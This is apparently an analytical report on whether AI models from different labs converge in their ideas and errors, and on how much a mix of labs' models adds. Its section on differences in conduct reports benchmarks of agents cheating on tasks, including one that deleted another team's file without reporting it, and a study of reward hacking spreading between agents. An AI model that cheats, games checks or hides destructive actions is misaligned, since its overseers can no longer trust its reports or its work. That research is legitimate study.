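Kim and colleagues tested both concerns with their résumé ratings. They first simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used one model, three-quarters of the applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, and with 20 random rankings the figure would be 0.3%. Using different models therefore removed most, but far from all, of the exclusion that a single model would cause. Some of the remaining exclusion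 may be deserved, because every firm should rank poorly suited applicants low.

The researchers then simulated a market in which each firm hires one person. When all the firms used the same randomly chosen model, the applicants with the highest human ratings were less likely to get a job than when the firms used different models. This fits the theory that sharing a model has a downside. But firms did best when they used only the latest models, one from each of five companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. The simulation didn't include a shared model that was more accurate than the alternatives, so it didn't reproduce Kleinberg and Raghavan's central result.

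When all the firms used the same model, applicants who found work tended to end up at firms they preferred, as earlier theory had predicted, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. But applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find a job, compared with about seven times as likely when the firms ranked people at random.

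## Why models from different labs come to resemble one another

The resemblance between models from different labs has several possible causes. The models represent the same world, are trained on much of the same text and on one another's output, go through similar post-training, and are built with common tools and goals. An employer who wants screening models that make different mistakes needs to know which causes lead models to make the same ones. The cause also affects whether the resemblance will last. Resemblance due to copying should fade if labs lose access to one another's models, while resemblance due to a shared world should grow as models improve. The causes can also combine, and most of the evidence fits more than one.

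### A shared world

Huh and colleagues argue that models become alike because they all approximate the same reality. If this is the main cause, models trained on entirely different data should still be alike, and they should be least alike on questions that have no factual answer.

The overlap between text models and image models supports the idea that models resemble one another because they learn about the same world. The overlap remains after correcting for chance, even though one model learned from words and the other from pixels. But a shared world explains similar representations and correct answers better than it explains similar ideas and mistakes. Models from many labs use a river as a metaphor for time, though no fact about the world makes it the right one. A shared world also gives us little reason to expect models to give the same wrong answer, except where partial knowledge of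 the truth makes one mistake more likely than the others.

### Shared text

Models may also agree because they learned from the same documents. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) reviews developers' papers to identify the data used to train prominent language models. Early versions of GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The early GPT, Llama and PaLM models were also trained on Wikipedia and collections of books.

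Shared sources are weaker evidence of similar training data than a measured overlap. Suppose two labs each keep 20% of the same archive. If they choose pages at random, only a fifth of one lab's pages will also be in the other's collection. If they apply the same quality filter, the collections will be identical. Developers' papers since 2023 no longer give enough detail to tell which case is closer to the truth. For example, Meta described the data for Llama 4 only as a mix of public and licensed material and information from its own products.

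Models from two labs could learn the same habits even if their training data had no documents in common, because English writers compare time to a river in millions of places. Shared culture would then matter more than shared documents. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) gave 21 models a verbal fluency task, in which the participant lists words that start with a given letter. For an average pair of models, 74% of the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one. The figure was 90% for pairs of Anthropic's models, so something specific to a lab matters too. The 74% is hard to interpret without the same figure for pairs of people, who also share a language.

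If shared text is the main cause, models should become less alike when labs buy exclusive data or train mostly in different languages. Researchers could test this directly by training the same network on two collections of text from different cultures, then checking whether the resulting models differ more than two models trained on the same collection.

### Copying between labs

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When a lab distils a competitor's model, the new model can acquire the original's recurring ideas and mistakes along with its skills.

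Accusations of such copying have grown quickly. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, it had accused more labs and reported much larger numbers. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who were after Claude's written reasoning. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of feeding their own users' conversations into Claude and training on its replies. The second practice is more directly relevant to open-ended answers, because users ask for stories and advice as well as code.

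The same month, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) made a similar accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They allege that six Chinese firms trained on the outputs of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation is the core of these firms' development strategy. However, they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, even though both came out later in 2025.

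In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected such accusations as lacking "any actual evidence" and said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Copying also happens between American labs. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

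An exchange with Claude affects another model only if it ends up in that model's training data, and the counts don't measure how many did. They are still large enough to matter, because post-training datasets of example answers ordinarily contain up to millions of examples, and even a tenth of 151 million exchanges would be a very large addition.

Labs can also copy one another without meaning to. People publish AI-written text, and developers then collect it from the web to train new models. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora is now AI-generated. They model a situation in which each lab trains on a mix of its original data and a shared pool of text written by all the labs' latest models.

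In a simplified example, 60% of lab A's metaphors for time use a river, and 20% of lab B's do. If both labs publish the same amount, 40% of the metaphors in the shared pool use a river. Each lab then trains its next model half on its original data and half on the pool, so A's share falls to 50% and B's rises to 30%. This halves the gap, but later rounds don't shrink it further, because the pool still averages 40% and each lab keeps its original data. The labs would become identical only if they discarded that data. Vu and colleagues also point out that a model can benefit from the pool by learning things its own data lacked.

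If copying is the main cause, a model should resemble the models it learned from more than it resembles equally capable models from elsewhere. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, one of the more similar pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study, fit this pattern, since the NSA, CISA and FBI name GPT-4o as one of DeepSeek's sources. One pair proves little, however, and the Kimi models would make a better test. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. If so, and if copying has a large effect, K3's answers should resemble Claude's more and GPT's less than K2's do.

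Some evidence suggests that labs don't copy everything. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM. The difference between families grew by 85% in how answers open and by 169% in how they close. If all five had imitated the same few American assistants wholesale, their openings and closings should have become more alike. But a lab can copy another model's reasoning and then train its own style, so the result only counts against wholesale imitation.

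### How preference training can narrow answers

Preference training is post-training on judges' choices between answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) attributes part of the sameness that follows it to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. When two answers are equally good, raters tend to score the more conventional one higher.

A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. In a standard form of preference training, the developers maximise the reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The best solution multiplies each answer's old probability p by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the ratings add α × log p to the reward, so that more probable answers earn more. Then e^(α log p/β) equals p^(α/β), and for equally good answers

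new probability ∝ p^(1 + α/β)

When α equals β, training squares the base model's probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, just as a temperature of 0.5 does to token probabilities. If a base model compares time to a river 60% of the time, a thief 30% and a sculptor 10%, those rates become 78%, 20% and 2% after training.

Preference training makes each model more repetitive. It can also make two labs' models more alike if the same image was already the most common in both, but less alike if their most common images differed. If both begin with the shares above, the chance that they produce the same image rises from 46% to 65%. If the second model instead begins with shares of 30%, 60% and 10%, making the thief its most common image, the chance falls from 37% to 31%.

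Qiu and colleagues measured similarity between models at each stage of two open training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The average embedding distance between the two fell from 0.252 after training on example answers to 0.172 after preference training, then to 0.164 after a final stage that rewarded correct results. The answers also became more alike in wording and sentence-level content, but less alike in headings, openings and closings. Tülu 3 builds on Meta's Llama 3.1, while OLMo 3 has its own base model. But the Allen Institute for AI developed both pipelines, so they have more in common than pipelines from two competing labs would.

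### Sameness before preference training

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the sameness begins in pretraining rather than in preference training, and that post-training only reveals and amplifies it. They first sampled 50 answers to each of Jiang and colleagues' 100 prompts from four models, and repeated this after every stage of post-training. The table gives the average similarity among a model's own answers.

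| Model | After example answers | After preference training | After rewards for correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion weights | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Most of the similarity is present after the first stage, and nearly the same prompts produce the most uniform answers at every stage. Fortier and colleagues call the later increase modest, which is fair for OLMo but less so for Tülu. The smaller Tülu model's similarity score of 0.706 is no higher than the scores Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers that express different ideas, so its answers may have been quite varied until preference training. Karouzos and colleagues (2026), cited by Qiu and colleagues, also found that diversity collapses at different stages in different pipelines.

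Fortier and colleagues tested whether example answers create a model's favourite metaphor for a topic or bring out one it already has. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 metaphors was about the five test topics or used the images the researchers were watching for. The trained model still had clear favourites for four of the topics, comparing time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its metaphors for hope varied more.

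The researchers then added one metaphor for each test topic and trained the model again. Before this, a topic's most common image had accounted for 39% of its metaphors on average. The share rose to 69% when the added example used that image. When the example used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers. Examples with food, such as time as a sandwich and doubt as a piece of sushi, did not have the intended effect. When asked for a metaphor about time in the exact wording of the training data, the model still used a river in 48% of its answers and never used a sandwich.

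Fortier and colleagues conclude that such training can amplify a favourite but can't introduce one, though their own follow-up shows that this holds only for a single example. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor, the model learned it after five to seven copies, which is less than 1% of the training examples. They tested this only with metaphors for time. A real post-training collection could easily contain seven river metaphors, especially if another model wrote it. The researchers reply that models also converge on many prompts that appear nowhere in their post-training data.

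### Favourites in base models

A base model can show the same narrowing without any post-training. When Fortier and colleagues prompted base models with "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the continuations compared time to things as varied as rubber bands and worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, each model used only a few metaphors.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
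|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

All three base models, each from a different developer, have the same favourite for doubt and the same favourite for language, and their favourites for hope are closely related. This is good evidence that some of the similarity between different labs' models arises before post-training.

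The result for time supports the opposite conclusion. The thief is the most likely image in two of the three base models, but the river dominates among finished assistants, as Schaeffer and colleagues' counts showed. Fortier and colleagues print three answers from the smaller OLMo 3 model, one from each stage of post-training, and all three use a river. Llama's most likely images for nostalgia, language and hope also changed when the researchers trained it on example answers. Post-training therefore seems to select among several images that are already likely in a base model, and different labs may end up selecting the same one. The prompts were worded differently, which may explain part of the change.

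The narrowing in base models also depends on the prompt. When the prompt gave three well-known metaphors as examples, 82% of the continuations compared time to a river. With three less conventional metaphors, 27% did, and 71% were spread over 26 images other than the river and the thief. Clichés in a prompt may lead the model to produce another cliché, so the prompt can cause some of the sameness it is meant to measure. The effect of the cheerful opening "Sure! Happy to help." is more convincing because that opening contains no metaphor.

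That opening is typical of AI assistants, and recent web text contains many of their conversations, so a base model that continues it with a conventional metaphor may be imitating earlier assistants. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining data may have included more of this text. The experiment therefore can't show whether sameness in a base model comes from human writing or from copying earlier assistants. Training a model only on text from before 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, would help separate the two. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that an image's frequency in pretraining text can't by itself predict which image a model will favour.

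The study was narrow in scope. Its stage-by-stage comparison used two open model families from one developer, and its training experiments used a single base model with 8 billion weights. Nearly everything after the first comparison concerned metaphors for five topics. The post-training set had about 1,000 examples, far fewer than developers use for commercial assistants. The results make it likely that pretraining supplies many of the favourites, but they don't show how much commercial post-training adds.

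### Habits of the field

Labs also make similar choices before training starts, and Huh and colleagues concede that these choices may account for part of the likeness. Almost all labs use transformers, partly because transformers consist largely of matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do quickly. A design that runs poorly on those chips costs more to test, so fewer labs try it. Labs also make similar choices because researchers move between them.

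Benchmarks also push models towards similar behaviour. A lab typically trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best scores. If every lab uses the same public tests, each will tend to keep whatever those tests reward, including wrong answers that a faulty answer key accepts. In their study of legal judgements, Patel and colleagues list behaviour optimised for benchmarks as one reason models may settle on a few highly probable kinds of response.

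The evidence that shared design and benchmarks make models alike is mostly indirect. Kim and colleagues' results can't separate the effect of a shared architecture from that of a shared base model. If shared design is the main cause, a model with a different architecture should differ noticeably from the others even when it is trained on the same text. If shared benchmarks are the main cause, models should be most alike on the kinds of task the benchmarks cover.

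### Converging on the truth or on a shared bias

Agreement between models is welcome when it comes from their being right. Colours are a plausible example. In Huh and colleagues' test, models trained on text arranged colour words in roughly the same pattern as the colours form in photographs. A quirk of English writing could hardly produce that pattern in pixels, so the models have probably captured something real about colour.

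The models' answers to Patel and colleagues' legal questions may show a shared bias. Answers from all six companies' models tended to match those of white, male, older and more educated respondents more closely than those of other people. The legal standard of what is reasonable is supposed to reflect the whole community, so favouring one part of it is a fault even if every model does it. The researchers call the finding suggestive and say it needs more systematic study.

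Bias and knowledge are easy to confuse in these answers. The models also gave answers more favourable to the government and to corporations than people did. For example, they set the limit on detaining immigrants before deportation at 90 days, while people set it at 10. This may reflect knowledge of US law, which sets a period of 90 days for deporting someone after a final removal order, rather than a bias towards the government.

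Neighbour overlap, CKA and the similarity of answers measure only whether models agree, so they can't distinguish truth from bias. One informative test is to compare models trained on different kinds of data, such as text, photographs or laboratory measurements. Agreement based on facts should persist, while a bias should change with the data that contains it. For the legal questions, researchers could compare models trained mainly on text from different countries and check each answer against local law and a representative survey.

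Another test is to look at errors on questions whose answers experts have checked. If models are converging on the truth, their shared mistakes should become rarer as they improve, and the remaining ones should have no consistent direction. If they share a bias, models from every lab should keep making errors in the same direction. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models are more similar to one another, even after accounting for the similarity that accuracy explains, which fits a shared bias. Faulty answer keys could produce the same trend, so the most useful questions to audit are the ones that all the best models get wrong.

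## How much diversity several labs add over copies of one model

The evidence on convergence suggests an argument that ten AI labs supply little more cognitive diversity than ten copies of one model. It has three premises:

1. Different labs' models represent the world in much the same way.
2. Models that represent the world in the same way propose the same ideas and miss the same ones.
3. The differences that remain between labs matter little for inquiry.

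"Copies" here means repeated runs of one model at its default settings. Different prompts and personas can make these runs more varied, but they can do the same for a group of models from different labs.

### Where the argument is weak

The best objection to the premise about representations is that the strongest evidence of similarity concerns broad categories, while a new idea may depend on fine distinctions. Language models seem to share more of these fine distinctions with one another, but few of the measurements compare models from different labs.

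The step from similar representations to similar ideas is even weaker, because later layers can use the same representation in different ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared pairs of models on questions they answered the same way and questions they answered differently. If similar representations led to similar answers, CKA should have been higher when the models agreed, but it was 0.906 when they agreed and 0.951 when they disagreed. The difference may not be real, because the sets varied in size and CKA tends to rise with fewer inputs, but the result gives no evidence that similar representations lead to similar answers.

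One can defend the conclusion without either premise by arguing from what models produce. Different labs' models often choose the same leading metaphor and fail the same test questions, whatever happens inside them. This argument is stronger, but its evidence comes from short tasks, while research takes many steps. If two labs' models make the same choice 90% of the time at each step of a project, they will agree on all of the first ten choices only 35% of the time. For two copies that agree 95% of the time at each step, the figure is 60%. Small differences can therefore add up, although two projects that take different routes may still reach the same result.

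Similarity scores do not measure many of the remaining differences that could matter to inquiry, such as whether a model cheats, which tools it can use and which problems its lab decides to work on.

None of these objections shows that using several labs' models adds much over using copies of one. How much it adds depends on whether a user wants an accurate average judgement, at least one solution to a hard problem, or a wide range of ideas.

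### Averaging judgements

Suppose someone averages the estimates of n models. Their errors all have the same variance σ² (the average squared error, if the errors average zero), and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With m independent sources, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

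Ten models count as ten sources if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at an error correlation of 0.5, any number of models is worth at most two independent ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives the exact gain from averaging raw errors only when the sources have equal error variances. The formula also doesn't account for any bias that shifts every estimate by the same amount, because such a shift doesn't change the correlation.

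With several labs there are two correlations, c between runs of one model and b between different labs' models. If L labs each contribute k runs, every run has k − 1 companions from its own lab and (L − 1)k from the others, so

effective number = Lk / (1 + (k − 1)c + (L − 1)kb)

Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.9 between copies of one model and 0.6 between models from different labs. The last column of the table shows how much averaging reduces the typical error (the square root of the variance).

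| Group | Effective number of sources | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model | 1.10 | 5% |
| Endless copies of one model | 1.11 | 5% |
| Two labs, one run each | 1.25 | 11% |
| Ten labs, one run each | 1.56 | 20% |
| Ten labs, endless runs each | 1.59 | 21% |
| Endless labs | 1.67 | 23% |

In this example, a single run from a second lab adds more independent evidence than any number of extra copies. Ten labs provide 43% more independent evidence than any number of copies of one model, a gain of only about half of one independent source.

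The invented correlations are close to those that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found when small models estimated quantities.

Kim and colleagues found 60% error agreement on one leaderboard, but it would be a mistake to put this into the formula as a correlation of 0.6. Error agreement measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose two models each miss 200 of 1,000 questions, and whether one misses a question is unrelated to whether the other does. They will both miss about 40. If one wrong option is especially tempting, they may choose the same wrong answer on 24 of those 40. Their error agreement is then 60%, but the correlation between their misses is zero.

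Several studies have measured the correlation directly, mostly for models that act as judges of other models' work.

| Group of judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 21 judges in *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten open-weight judges tested by Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, tested by Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |

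(The last figure follows from the correlation by the formula.)

The formula assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated, but in the group of nine, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A second method, which doesn't make this assumption, still gave 2.16 for that group, almost the same as the formula's 2.18.

A panel with a small effective number of judges can still outperform each of its members, as the 21-judge panel in *SynthAVE* did. But unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain and colleagues note that even when all ten open-weight judges agree, their votes provide only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would.

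Most of these groups don't include copies of one model for comparison, so the nearest substitute is a set of judges from the same family. By the formula, the correlations in *SynthAVE* imply that an unlimited number of judges from one family would be equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, compared with 2.9 if they came from different families. Hossain and colleagues found a similar difference on one dataset, where the correlation was 0.19 higher within families than across them. However, they conclude that changing the family, the prompt style or the training seed doesn't remove the shared errors. For the three leading models, faulty reference answers may also account for some of the correlation.

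### Finding at least one solution

In a search for a proof or a new material, failed attempts waste only time if one eventually succeeds, so the useful measure is coverage, the share of problems that at least one member of a group solves. If models from two labs each solve 50 of 100 problems, including 40 that both solve, together they solve 50 + 50 − 40 = 60. If their successes were independent, both would solve about 25 of the same problems, and together they would solve about 75.

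We can't tell from the figure of 60 what the second lab adds unless we know what a second run of the first model would solve. If the first model always solves the same 50 problems, another run adds nothing, but if it has a 50% chance on each of the 100 problems, two runs will solve about 75.

Real models fall between these extremes. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled 127 runs, including 32 of GPT-5, on 290 difficult mathematics problems.

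| Runs | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run | 85 |
| GPT-5, two runs | 101 |
| GPT-5, eight runs | 123 |
| GPT-5, 32 runs | 134 |
| The same, plus 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent | 152 |
| The same, plus 79 runs of other models | 165 |

Repeated runs of GPT-5 helped a lot at first and then levelled off. The researchers drew ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, but it solved none. ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI system, solved 18 more problems, though it had a web search tool that the other systems lacked. All the remaining runs, including runs of rival companies' models, added only 13. Epoch AI concludes that models don't have very different skill profiles, even when they come from different developers.

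The comparison is rough because the groups differed in size and strength. A weak rival model with a few runs may add little because it is weak rather than because it resembles GPT-5.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) allows a comparison with more closely matched numbers of tries. It tests whether agents can turn informal descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications. Three runs of one model each solved 56% to 58% of 581 problems, and together they solved 439. Three models from different companies together solved 486. The best of the three runs solved about 336, so repeating one model accounted for roughly two-thirds of the improvement from 336 to 486, and using different models accounted for the rest. Part of that remaining gain of 47 problems may reflect model quality, because a group that includes a stronger model than the repeated one will solve more problems even if all the models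 work alike. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84 problems that neither of the other two models in the mixed group solved.

More recent models overlap heavily in the problems they solve. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on human-written puzzles. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 127 of the 139 puzzles that Claude Opus 5.5 solved, so adding Opus 5.5, the rival lab's latest model, would have gained 12 puzzles. Adding GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor from the same lab as GPT-6.1 Sol, would have gained 13. The largest gain, 18 puzzles, would have come from the older Claude Opus 4.8, although it solved fewer puzzles overall than Opus 5.5.

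In *Puzzling-Bench*, 25.9% of the puzzles were solved by all nine models, and 91.2% by at least one. Some of that gap may be due to luck rather than complementary skill. If each model has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, at least one of the nine will usually solve it, but nine copies of one such model would be just as likely to succeed. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) develops tests to separate such sampling noise from real specialisation. A user may also score below 91.2%, because reaching it requires recognising a correct answer among the nine. This is easy if the answers are proofs that a computer can check, but hard if they are explanations for a disease.

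### Widening the range of ideas

For open-ended prompts, one model's answers resemble each other more than they resemble other models' answers. Part of that difference is style, so it doesn't measure how many new ideas a second lab adds.

Counting the different ideas in a set of answers would show how much diversity several labs add. Suppose every model gives its favourite idea 80% of the time and an unusual one otherwise. Ten copies of one model will produce about three different ideas. Ten models from different labs will also produce about three if they share a favourite, even if their wording differs. If each has its own favourite, they will produce eight or more. The metaphors for time are close to the case of a shared favourite, and those for nature may be closer to the case of separate favourites. Jiang and colleagues warn that groups of models may lack real diversity if the models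 share training data and post-training methods, which is right for prompts with a common favourite but doesn't hold for every prompt.

A second lab's model can also help by replacing the first lab's model on some questions. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared 18 open models from four families and found that none gave the most varied set of answers to every question. Among prompts from real conversations, more than five models were each the clear winner on at least 5%. The most promising approach was to pick the best model for each question. This approach benefits from having several labs to choose from, but all the answers to a given question still come from one model.

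### Mixing models or resampling the best one

Experiments can also directly compare the results of a mixed group and a group of copies. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* for a method in which several models each answer a request and another model combines their answers into one. They used six answers and the same combining model in both cases. A GPT-4-based judge compared each result with GPT-4's own answer.

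| Source of the answers | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| WizardLM, the best of the six models, alone | 53.1% |
| dbrx, the weakest, alone | 25.4% |
| Six different models, combined | 59.1% |
| Six answers from WizardLM, combined | 65.7% |

The mixture and the copies both beat the best single answer, but the copies did much better. The mixture included some much weaker models, and their poor answers hurt the result more than their variety helped. Across about 70 combinations of three specialised models, Li and colleagues found that higher average accuracy and more diverse answers both improved the result. Accuracy mattered more on all three tests, and on one test of reasoning about computer code its effect was three times as large as that of diversity.

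With the earlier correlations of 0.9 between copies and 0.6 between labs, averaging the best model's estimate with one from another lab's model is better than averaging two runs of the best model only if the other model's typical error is less than about 18% larger than the best model's. Above that threshold, the other model's lower accuracy outweighs the benefit of its greater independence.

Mixing works better when the models are equally good, but it still doesn't clearly beat combining answers from one model. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each scored about 66% on a general knowledge test. Six combined answers from Qwen scored 69.0%, six from Llama scored 71.3%, and three from each scored 70.7%. The mixture scored above the average of the two single-model groups but below the better one. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added a second model after combining 30 answers from Qwen. Adding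 Llama raised accuracy by about 2 points, and adding a model that was 5% worse than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5. The gain from Llama fits the mathematics runs, where a new model helped most after extra copies had stopped helping.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about mixing models in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They formed groups of two to 16 agents from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and gave mixed groups and groups of copies the same number of calls. The agents either voted or debated for four rounds. On seven tests of reasoning and knowledge, 16 copies averaged 65.3% when they voted, and four mixed agents scored 67.3%. The best mixed groups reached 71.5%, while groups of copies never exceeded 65.5%.

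The score for copies is an average over the three models, so the study shows that mixing beats the average model but not that it beats the best one. If 16 copies scored 55% with one model, 65% with another and 75% with the third, a mixture scoring 71% would beat the 65% average but not the best model. The two studies are therefore compatible. Resampling is usually the better choice for someone who knows which model is best for a task, while a mixture can protect someone who doesn't know from choosing a weak one. Both studies used small or older models, and Yang and colleagues say that the result may not extend to larger ones.

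The models in the mixture may not have reasoned very differently, either. Yang and colleagues converted each agent's reasoning into an embedding and calculated how many distinct directions the embeddings effectively spanned, where 1 means all the reasoning was the same. On one set of science questions, copies of one model that voted scored 1.20 and mixed models scored 1.25. The mixed models were still more accurate, at 83.8% compared with 81.3%, so either small differences in reasoning were enough to help or the embeddings didn't capture the differences that mattered.

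Mixing models helped because they gave different answers, and having the models debate those answers did not add to the benefit. The best mixed groups scored 71.3% when they debated, almost the same as when they voted. A mixed group of four debaters scored 66.3%, compared with 65.5% for 16 debating copies of one model.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) found the same weakness in debate more generally. It audited nine studies of systems in which several agents communicate. These systems often looked better than a single model because the studies compared them with one answer from that model, even though the systems made many more calls. The systems beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times. Against baselines with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the systems were 4.2 percentage points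 less accurate on average.

A simple model from the same paper shows how debate can reduce accuracy. Suppose each round corrects 30% of the agents that are wrong and misleads 10% of those that are right. If 80% start out right, the first round corrects 6% of all agents and misleads 8%, so accuracy falls to 78%. Further rounds lower it towards 75%, where the two effects balance. At these rates, debate raises accuracy only in groups that start below 75%.

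### Differences in conduct

Models that give similar answers can still behave very differently when they work on their own. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

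| Model | Lab | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

This is strong evidence against the premise that the remaining differences are small, since an agent that fakes a passing test can waste months of research. But the lab doesn't fully explain how much a model cheats. The gap in cheating between two Google models is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the test. The lab does seem to matter in some cases, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

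Variety in conduct also isn't valuable in the way variety in ideas is. Adding Gemini 3.8 Flash to a team of GPT-6.2 Astra agents would make the team less trustworthy, even though it would be more diverse. Having several labs helps here because users can choose the model that behaves best, and because rivals' models can check one another. A model with a different base mostly won't share any hidden faults in the weights that copies have in common.

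That protection may weaken when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the same happens in teams that mix labs, one badly behaved model could lead the others to behave the same way, which would remove the benefit of mixing them. Agents that work separately and submit their results to a common check would be less exposed.

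### What a lab adds besides its model

Besides their models' weights, labs can differ in their private data, their tools, their staff's research aims, and what they decide their models should work on. Most of the experiments above exclude these differences by giving every model the same question and the same material.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all the agents in a group receive the same evidence, exchanging messages cannot add information about the right answer, although it can help them make better use of what they have. If each agent holds different evidence, communication can add information. Ten copies of one model with access to ten hospitals' records could therefore know more between them than ten labs' models that have all read the same web pages. In practice, the agents must also share and use what they know. When he split the evidence for a decision between debating agents,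 they were less accurate than if they had guessed among the four options.

Tools can matter in the same way, as ChatGPT Agent's web search did in mathematics. But a company doesn't need a second model to vary the data or tools. It could give copies of one model access to different databases, just as OpenAI gave one of its systems a search tool that another lacked. Having separate labs changes who controls the access. A drug company's records or a research laboratory's failed experiments may be available to only one AI lab, and then only that lab's model can draw on them.

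The most important thing several labs add may be separate decisions about what to research, which could matter even if they all used the same model. Suppose that a good but unusual project has a 20% chance of approval at any one lab. If there is only one lab, the project will probably never start. If ten labs decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A single lab running a million copies doesn't get this benefit if one committee decides what they all work on. The lab could assign some copies to ideas the committee rejects, but it would have to keep funding work it expects to fail.

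The 89% figure depends on labs deciding independently, which they don't. They compete for the same customers, hire from the same pool of researchers and aim for the same benchmarks. They may also come to rely on AI models to choose their projects. If those models all rate the unusual project poorly, ten labs could turn it down for the same reason. The extra diversity would then depend on people at different labs still choosing projects themselves.
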